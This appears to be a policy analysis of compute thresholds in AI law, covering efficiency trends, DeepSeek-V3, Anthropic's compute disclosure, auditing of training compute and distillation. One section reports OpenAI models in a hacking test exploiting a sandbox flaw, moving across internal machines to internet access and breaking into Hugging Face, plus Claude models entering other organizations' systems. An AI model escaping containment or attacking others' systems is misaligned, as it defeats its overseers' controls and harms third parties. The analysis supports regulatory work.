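| Ho and colleagues, 2024 (pretraining only) | 2.8× | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3× | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 1.6 × 10^24 | 20 |
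| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (most capable models) | 6× | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 (best algorithms at each date) | 9× | 1.4 × 10^23 | 13 |
| Catch-up estimates | 16× to 60× | 2.4 × 10^22 to 4.6 × 10^20 | 10 to 7 |

The catch-up question is the closest to what a drafter needs to know, because a capable model can fall outside the law whether its developer used better algorithms or copied a stronger model. A rate of threefold a year is therefore probably too low for this purpose. The catch-up figures are too unstable to put in a statute, but they give reason to expect that the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling faster than the 2024 study implies.

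### How far to trust a constant rate

The formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate every year and for models of every size, but neither assumption is reliable. Progress sometimes comes in large steps. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer alone, the 2017 design behind most current language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

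Small errors in the rate also compound. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the 2024 estimate implies a total compute saving of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues found no saving that large between any two actual models in their data. Some techniques help only large models, and others stop helping as models grow. Ho and colleagues warn that their work is not compelling evidence that anyone can train an extremely small model to match a much larger one. The 2025 study also assumes the same rate at every scale, because there was too little data to test whether the rate varies with scale.

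The formula is therefore more useful for deciding whether a threshold needs review in a year or two than for setting one meant to last a decade. Epoch AI and its coauthors say regular updates could solve the problem if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. They doubt updates will be enough, because developers are also changing how they train models after pretraining, and how much capability each method adds per operation is poorly understood.

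Limits on large training runs probably wouldn't slow gains in algorithmic efficiency much. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute the original experiments for each one used. Nine used a negligible amount. About half would have been possible even if a government had capped researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true requirements were higher, but researchers working under a cap would have used their compute more carefully.

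### DeepSeek-V3

A drafter can also test the threshold against a real model, with no need to extrapolate. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) gives the two numbers that the standard formula needs, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of text:

C = 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 30 times below the American threshold and three times below the European one.

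The hardware figures support the estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, so the estimate implies that each chip averaged about 343 trillion operations per second. That is a plausible 35% of the peak speed the Commission assumes for the similar H100. Later training stages added about 5% to the chip-hours, which would bring the total to roughly 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek-V3 outperformed other open models at the time and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models. According to Heim and Koessler, the most advanced models of 2024 were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched leading models with a third or less of the compute typical of frontier models.

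The eight-month rate comes fairly close to predicting DeepSeek's training compute. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model to take more than 10^25 operations to train. By December 2024, 21 months later, matching it should have taken at least 1.6 × 10^24 operations. GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-4, and on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* the difference is equivalent to about 2.75 times as much compute. That raises the prediction for matching GPT-4o to at least 4.5 × 10^24 operations, somewhat more than DeepSeek used.

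Most of the saving in operations came from the model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A few sub-networks, called experts, process every token. A router scores the other experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores.

If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others learn little and some chips sit idle. Earlier designs penalized the model for uneven routing during training, but this could make it worse at its main task. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

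A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations to train on the same text, 18 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. This ratio overstates the saving, since a dense model could probably perform as well with fewer parameters. A regulator who mistakenly counted total parameters would put DeepSeek-V3 well above the European threshold.

DeepSeek also trained the model to predict more than one token ahead, which improved its benchmark results. Several of its other techniques saved time, memory or money without reducing the number of operations. The model does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which makes each operation faster but doesn't change how many are counted. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets chips compute while they exchange data. Multi-head latent attention compresses the information that the model stores while it generates text. These techniques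 don't change the amount of compute counted toward a threshold, but they let a company with a small budget afford more operations.

The best-known figure in the report is the $5.576 million cost, which DeepSeek calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It covers only the official training run, not the earlier research and test runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of training the DeepSeek-R1 model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 near the end of V3's training. A newcomer would have had to spend far more to produce the same model from scratch.

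DeepSeek's narrow figure is still the relevant one for a scope clause, because a test based on the cost of the training run would exclude much the same costs. The $100 million condition in SB 1047 was about 18 times that figure.

DeepSeek's next models stayed in the same range. Epoch AI's database puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, at 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Raffel writes in *When will language models be good enough?* that by mid-2026 there were many reports of open-weight models, which anyone can download, approaching the usefulness of the leading closed models of late 2025 as coding agents. Some people ran them on modest consumer hardware.

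A model that small is very unlikely to have taken 10^26 operations to train. A model with 30 billion active parameters, for example, would need about 556 trillion tokens of pretraining data to reach that total, more than 37 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The reports cover only coding, and the models do well only with good supporting software. But if the reports are right, open models far below the threshold were less than a year behind the frontier in coding.

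### Why new dangers might still appear above the threshold first

Large developers benefit from better algorithms too. Pilz and colleagues base their argument on this point, and it is the main reply to the worry that efficiency gains make compute thresholds useless. They write a model's performance as

performance = f(h(investment))

where h is the number of operations a developer can buy for a given sum and f is the performance it gets from those operations. Both improve over time, with two results. Reaching a fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can do it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

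In one thought experiment, a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some dangerous capability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to build one first, then the medium-sized company, and eventually the individual. By the time the individual can, the large company has moved on to stronger models. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first among the developers that spend the most on compute, and then spread to others.

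A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once algorithmic efficiency has improved a hundredfold. At the published rates, this takes roughly four and a half years if the compute needed halves every eight months, or two and a half years if efficiency improves sixfold a year. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to learn from the large developers what is coming and to prepare defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. They conclude that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

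There is good evidence that compute has mattered at the frontier. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale and 5% to 40% to better algorithms. Algorithms account for a larger share in the later study, where the capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 points a year and better algorithms alone would have provided about 0.3 points. Even so, a developer that stopped increasing its compute would have fallen behind. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds on the similar ground that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

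Pilz and colleagues first assume, for simplicity, that developers' budgets stay constant, that everyone gets access to new algorithms at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions increases the leaders' advantage, since large companies have increased their spending fastest and keep many of their discoveries secret. Dropping the third reduces it, since a group that could never afford to train a leading model may be able to download one, pay to use one or steal one.

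They also discuss exceptions. Smaller developers catch up with the leaders on tasks where performance above a certain ceiling is of little practical use. This is especially worrying for weapons, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous pathogen doesn't become safer when a large company has a better one, and the better model may not be able to find a cure. Specialized models may also be exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

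### Hooker's criticism

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) is much harsher, calling current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker considers the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain and too quick to change for a fixed number to work. Like Governor Newsom in the SB 1047 veto, Hooker warns that small models can escape the scrutiny they need.

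Much of the evidence comes from small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Aya 23 also easily outperformed BLOOM, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average score of the best models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner training data, better training methods and new designs, and expects that a future replacement for today's neural networks could make any existing threshold irrelevant. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) lists the same two comparisons among the main points of a later Hooker essay, *On the slow death of scaling*.

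These examples compare numbers of parameters, so they don't directly measure savings in training compute. They show that smaller developers can catch up with fewer resources, as Pilz and colleagues would expect, but because Falcon and BLOOM were not the most capable models of 2024, beating them doesn't show that new capabilities first appear in small models.

Hooker also headed the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. Aya 23 is one of the lab's models, and Cohere drew on the essay for *The Limits of Thresholds*, its guide for policymakers. Cohere sells smaller models and so has an interest in how regulators treat them, though this doesn't make the comparisons wrong.

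The specific numbers are harder to defend. Hooker points out that none of the policies adopted by 2024 explained why the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. Ideally, a legislature would set it at the point where researchers expect a particular danger to appear. Researchers can't yet identify that point, because scaling laws are much less reliable for practical abilities than for prediction error, and many are based on fewer than a hundred models. Coding performance has improved predictably over a very wide range of compute, but some other abilities have improved erratically.

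Pilz and colleagues could accept all of this, because their argument requires only that the developers using the most compute will usually reach a dangerous capability first. It doesn't depend on knowing how much compute that capability takes, so a legislature can't use it to decide where to put the threshold.

### What the reply assumes about frontier models

Pilz and colleagues make a claim about the order in which developers reach new capabilities, so their argument supports a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations only if the leading developers train their most advanced models with more than that. If those developers use less, a new danger can still appear first at a large company, as Pilz and colleagues predict, but in a model that the law doesn't cover.

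In 2023 the assumption looked reasonable. The compute used for the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, and GPT-4 had just passed 10^25 operations. At that pace the largest training runs would have passed 10^26 by the end of 2024, but no known model had done so as of February 2025. The assumption has since failed for at least one leading developer. Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) reports that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train.

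That doesn't refute Pilz and colleagues, since Anthropic is still a large buyer of compute. But it means a legislature relying on their argument may need a lower threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is a weaker objection to such a threshold. Its training compute was below even the European threshold, but it matched existing leading models rather than reaching a new level of capability.

How the threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model that reaches some known level of danger, the legislature would have to lower the threshold by a factor of g each year. To cover only the most advanced models, which is the aim in finding (k) of SB 53, the legislature would have to adjust the threshold in line with the compute that leading developers use. For most of the past decade, that would have meant raising it.

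## Checking which real models and incidents fall below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, said so in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article about how AI companies could measure and limit their own progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, repeated it on X and said that it mattered for regulation. Both added that outsiders usually overestimate how much compute Claude models take.

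### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic did not publish a training-compute total for any model or name the models that were below 10^26. "Most" refers to the number of models, and Anthropic sells small, cheap models as well as large ones, so the statement would be true if all the small models and only one or two of the stronger ones were below the threshold.

The total includes reinforcement learning. The forum user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed this on X. Without that clarification, Anthropic could have been describing pretraining alone, and the totals that count under state law might have been well above the threshold.

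Anthropic also has not explained whether it counted the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission counts that compute, but the state laws don't mention it. Anthropic hasn't explained how it treats a model that continues the training of an earlier one either. The state definitions add later modifications to the original training run, so the count for a new version built on an old one should start from the old one's total. A model that Anthropic puts slightly below 10^26 could be above it under another reasonable method.

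The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, describes three models that Anthropic had not released. Two scored higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, on AECI, the company's internal index of results from many benchmarks. The newest scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed whether these models are above the threshold, which matters because SB 53 applies from the start of training and requires large developers to report on risks from internal use.

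### What outsiders infer

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, guessed in a reply to backslashN that training Anthropic's largest models, sold as Mythos and Fable, probably took more than 10^26 operations, and that training Opus 5.5 probably did too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 through 4.8 were probably below that threshold and Opus 5.0 possibly was.

Nesov had previously put the early Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. The estimate worked backward from what Anthropic charges. The price of a model's output, combined with assumptions about profit margins and how efficiently the chips run, suggests how many active parameters the model has. A further assumption about the number of training tokens per parameter then gives the training compute. With 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, the standard formula gives

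C = 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

C = 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The second result is about a quarter of the first and falls below the American threshold, which the first exceeds. The number of parameters enters the calculation twice, directly and through the number of tokens, so any error in it is squared in the total. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so the new guess isn't independent evidence for it.

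An error of this size makes outside estimates a poor basis for enforcement. The Commission expects a developer's own estimate to be accurate to within 30%. If an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, it must be below 2.5 × 10^25 or above 4 × 10^26 to show which side of 10^26 a model is on. Many of the models a regulator would want to ask about probably fall between those figures.

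Newer models don't always take more training compute either. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was more capable and came out about six months later. This is also an outside estimate, but the comparison can be right even if both totals are somewhat wrong.

Reinforcement learning helps explain how a later model can be better with less compute. On AECI, GPT-4o scored 127 and GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, scored 137. The reasoning model o3 scored 149, even though its pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, was barely better than GPT-4o's. OpenAI could gain more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by pretraining a bigger one. Training compute may not keep falling, since Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more again.

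### If frontier models don't need 10^26 operations

The case for a fixed threshold of 10^26 assumes that the most advanced models lie above it. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, that is still true of Anthropic's best models, but the ones just behind them fall below it. The important uncertain case is Opus 5.5, which scored 177.4 on AECI, two points below Fable 5.2 and one point above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The one-point lead means little, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one. But if Opus 5.5 was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, all three states' definitions of a frontier model exclude a model about as capable as OpenAI's best public one.

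Successors to the models above the threshold may fall below it. Nesov supposes that Fable 5, released in June 2026, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that Anthropic's newer methods get three times as much out of each operation. Anthropic could then train an equally good model with 10^26 operations, and any further gain in efficiency would put that model below the American threshold. Both the operation count and the threefold gain are guesses, but a threefold gain is modest compared with most of the annual rates researchers have published.

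Kaplan goes further and, according to 机器之心's summary of the article, thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even without slowing its research. Algorithmic progress has accounted for most recent gains, and a large share of a company's compute now goes to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A leading company may therefore need enormous compute overall but use a fairly small part of it to train any one model.

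Companies that have already trained a frontier model would remain frontier developers, since SB 53 sets no date on which that status ends. A newcomer that never exceeded 10^26 operations would not become one, so it would not have to write a safety framework, whatever its revenue and however good its models were.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service that fetched software packages. KQED reported that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They then targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, as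 a possible source of the test's answers, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials, among other methods.

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face itself stopped the intrusion, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that was not. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems.

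SB 53 had been in force for six months. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the Hugging Face hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold. That wording doesn't make clear whether the hack involved too little compute or too little harm.

### Which part of SB 53 left it out

A developer has to report an incident under SB 53 only if it involves a frontier model and also meets the definition of a "critical safety incident". OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders can't tell whether the incident met the first condition. The second can be checked against the text of the law, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

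- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

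OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody has reported a death or injury, and no reported loss comes near the scale that SB 53 requires for a catastrophic risk. The first three kinds of incident therefore don't cover the break-in, however much compute the models took to train.

The fourth has no injury requirement, but it applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to argument, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, while this clause covers deceiving the developer to get around its controls. KQED also notes that nobody told the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

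OpenAI would have a better defense in arguing that the conduct wasn't "deceptive". Exploiting a flaw in a software service gets around a control, but it doesn't obviously deceive the company that runs the service. A regulator would also have to show that the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state could have argued that the fourth clause applied, but the case would have been difficult.

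The table shows what would have happened under different versions of the law, assuming that the fourth clause does not apply and that training each model took more than 10^25 operations.

| Version of SB 53 | If the models took more than 10^26 operations | If they took between 10^25 and 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| As enacted | No report required | No report required |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25, same incident definition | No report required | No report required |
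| Same threshold, break-ins reportable without injury | Report required | No report required |
| Both changes | Report required | Report required |

The harm requirement was therefore enough by itself to exclude the incident. Lowering the compute threshold would have made no difference unless the legislature had also changed the definition.

The vetoed SB 1047 supports this conclusion. Its compute threshold was no broader than SB 53's, but its advantage on this incident was a broader definition of a safety incident, which required no injury. The definition included a covered model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Pho reports that Senator Wiener thinks Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

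McCandlish gives a different account. In September, Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions, as background, AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to McCandlish, the report says incidents like these fall outside the law because of the 10^26 threshold.

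The text of SB 53 doesn't support that as a full explanation of the OpenAI case. That explanation may fit incidents in general better, because an incident involving a model below the threshold wouldn't have to be reported even if the model injured someone. The three Claude incidents could have involved such models. McCandlish's employer also has a position in this debate and has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

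The state's own summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists broader incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies among the report's recommendations. The recommendation for broader reporting suggests that the compute threshold isn't the only cause of the gap.

### Checking a total that the developer keeps private

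SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish a model's training compute, and each developer decides for itself whether it has a frontier model. If a company releases a strong model without the transparency report required for frontier models, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while government bodies verify what they claim. Those bodies need to check a company's claim to be below the threshold first, because if they accept it, the company may not have to make any others.

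The regulator only has to establish which side of the threshold the model is on, and it can do that from confidential records without making the total public. California already exempts reports of critical safety incidents from its public records law, and a drafter could exempt compute records too.

The quickest check uses only the number of chip-hours, which limits the total computation because no chip can exceed its peak speed. At the 989 trillion operations per second that the Commission assumes for an H100, one chip can do at most 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so reaching 10^26 takes at least 28 million chip-hours. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, so the minimum is 14 million. If a developer's records list fewer than 14 million H100-hours for all stages of a model's training, the regulator can conclude that the model is below the American threshold without knowing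 anything about its design.

DeepSeek-V3 would easily pass this test. Its 2.788 million chip-hours, on chips similar to the H100, could have produced at most about 2 × 10^25 operations. That maximum is below California's threshold but above the EU's, so the EU regulator would need the more exact calculation from the model's parameters and tokens.

For larger runs, the regulator can ask for both the model's parameter and token counts and the chip-hours used, then check whether they imply similar amounts of compute. Suppose a developer reports a model with 300 billion active parameters, pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. That comes to 5.4 × 10^25 operations. In reinforcement learning, the model generated 10 trillion tokens and trained on all of them, which adds 2.4 × 10^25, for a total of 7.8 × 10^25. If the company's records show 60 million H100-hours, the chips ran at about 37% of their 16-bit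 peak, which is plausible.

If the records show 150 million hours, the same total implies that the chips ran at 15% of their peak. The developer may have had technical trouble or left part of the training out of the total. If the records show 25 million hours, the chips would have had to run at 88% of their peak, so the developer probably used 8-bit arithmetic or did some of the work on chips that aren't in the records. None of these results proves a violation, but the regulator can use them to decide what to ask next.

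To work out training compute from chip-hours, the regulator has to know which chips the developer used and how precise the arithmetic was. On older chips, 8-bit arithmetic is about twice as fast as 16-bit. On Nvidia's Rubin chips it is 4.4 times as fast, according to Nesov. State law counts operations the same way at any precision, so the same number of Rubin chip-hours could put a model well above or well below the threshold, depending on the precision used.

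Even an honest estimate may not settle a close case, because with the Commission's 30% margin, a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 could be on either side of the American threshold. The invented model, at 7.8 × 10^25, is just inside that range. In a case this close, the regulator should see the training logs and recalculate the total with every disputed item included, such as synthetic data or the training of an earlier version. If that total is still below 10^26, the dispute about what to count doesn't change which side of the threshold the model is on.

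These checks depend on complete records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company keep a database of everything it runs on its chips, listing the type of work, user, chip type, chip-hours, model and data. The database is meant to verify how much compute a company devotes to improving AI capabilities, but an auditor could also use it to add up all the runs that went into one model. Dean and Larsen warn that their basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think stronger auditing could hold the error in measuring a company's overall compute use to about 6%. The error for a single model could be larger if staff recorded some of its training under another model's name or as research.

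Companies may soon give some outsiders the access this would take. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check the company's figures, including those on how it allocates compute. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. These arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them or limit what the evaluators may tell the state.

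California could use state-registered auditors instead. In September, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI models comply with state law. That assessment includes whether a model counts as a frontier model, so an auditor could inspect the logs and tell the state only whether training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. The legislature would still have to require developers to open those logs for models they say are below the threshold. Otherwise, the developers whose claims most need checking could decline the audit by saying the law doesn't apply to them.

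None of this would reveal a developer that reports nothing. Regulators could look for large clusters of chips, but smaller runs are easier to hide. Ten thousand H100s running at half their peak speed can perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 70 days, less than a third of the time needed for 10^26. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous models may soon be trained on clusters too small for inspectors to watch. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and thinks matching Anthropic's best public models would still take more than 10^26 operations.

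## Counting the compute behind a distilled model

A developer's complete chip records can still leave out most of the computation behind a model that learned from a stronger one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes distillation as a process in which a "student" model picks up the knowledge and abilities of a "teacher" model by training on its outputs. The student's own training may be fairly small, but its abilities also depend on the teacher's much larger training run. A legislature has to decide whether any of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total.

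### How a student learns from a teacher

In the original method, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. After the words "She poured the tea into a", a teacher might give "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "flask" 3%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

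loss = −Σ p_i × ln(q_i)

where p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. In ordinary pretraining, p is 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for every other token, so the model learns only that this particular writer chose "cup". From the teacher's probabilities, the student also learns that "mug" would have been reasonable and "flask" unusual. It therefore learns more from each token of text.

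In the other common method, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the term "distillation" inaccurate here, but the usage is widespread. This method causes more trouble for lawmakers because it requires only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can collect. To match a full set of probabilities, a developer generally has to run the teacher itself.

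The student needs less compute partly because it is usually smaller, so each token takes fewer operations. It can also skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many failed attempts as it learns to reason. The student can train on the successful attempts alone. DistilBERT, an early example of a distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT model with 40% fewer parameters. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute used for BERT.

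### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. The company also collected about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions from R1, and used them to fine-tune smaller open models, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone.

The table gives the results on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%.

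| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

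On all three tests, the 14-billion-parameter distilled model outscored the 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but lost nearly two-thirds of it on AIME, and did only a little better than guessing on the science questions.

Transferring these skills took very little computation. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distill R1 at around 4 billion tokens, or about 5,000 per sample. For the largest student in the table, one pass through that text takes

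C = 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) = 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

Epoch estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly 5,000 times as many as the distillation. But this comparison leaves out the student's pretraining. DeepSeek used very little compute to add reasoning to a capable model that Alibaba had already pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens. That pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as R1.

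Developers have since made small models that come close to large ones on a wider range of tasks. When people compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini, they preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, used a sixth as many training tokens as the best open models of its size and outperformed them on several benchmarks. Epoch treats that sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, since Olmo 3's developers made other improvements too.

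Epoch guesses that distillation lets a developer approach broad frontier capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad abilities. Small students tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and developers may tune them for well-known benchmarks. The savings can be far larger for a narrow skill such as competition mathematics. For a legislature worried about one dangerous skill, these narrow savings may matter more than the savings on broad capabilities.

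### One student, three totals

The compute behind a distilled model comes from training the teacher, running the teacher to produce data, and training the student. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens of text. The company trains a student with 50 billion active parameters from scratch on that text and another 10 trillion tokens of ordinary data.

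Teacher's training: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Data generation: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

Student's training: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

| What counts | Student's total | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Student's training and data generation | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
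| All three | 1.34 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Every row describes the same student model, but the counting rule determines whether its compute falls below both thresholds, between them or above both.

Data generation is the largest part of the middle total because the teacher has eight times as many active parameters as the student. Generating a token takes a third as many operations per active parameter as training on it, so generating the data takes more compute than training the student on it once the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters.

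But few developers generate that much text. Microsoft's phi-4 used synthetic data heavily, and Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. At that ratio, data generation would add only 1.5 × 10^24 operations to the invented student's total, which would stay below the European threshold. Counting data generation will push some models near a threshold over it, but it usually matters much less than counting the teacher's training.

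### Which parts count, and who says so

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the middle position. Providers must count the operations used to generate synthetic data, but they need not count the training of a "parent" model used in distillation. Recital 111 of the AI Act supports the first requirement, listing synthetic data generation among the activities that belong in the total.

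The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public text. If the invented company published its 10 trillion tokens, it could argue that the student's total had fallen from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, although the student would be no weaker. This would also give its competitors the data, which might deter it. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the exception to data that others had already published.

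*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes such an exception for "pre-existing open resources". Otherwise it calls for counting all the compute a project uses, including the teacher's training, to close the "distillation loophole". It allows reasonable estimates where exact figures aren't available, such as when the teacher is another company's closed model, and would require developers to list each part of the total separately. Under these principles, the invented student's total would be 1.34 × 10^26. If the same company had used R1 as its teacher, R1's training wouldn't count, because anyone can download R1 for free. The exception spares small developers from tracing the history of every free tool they use, but it also means the training of a strong open teacher adds nothing to its students' totals.

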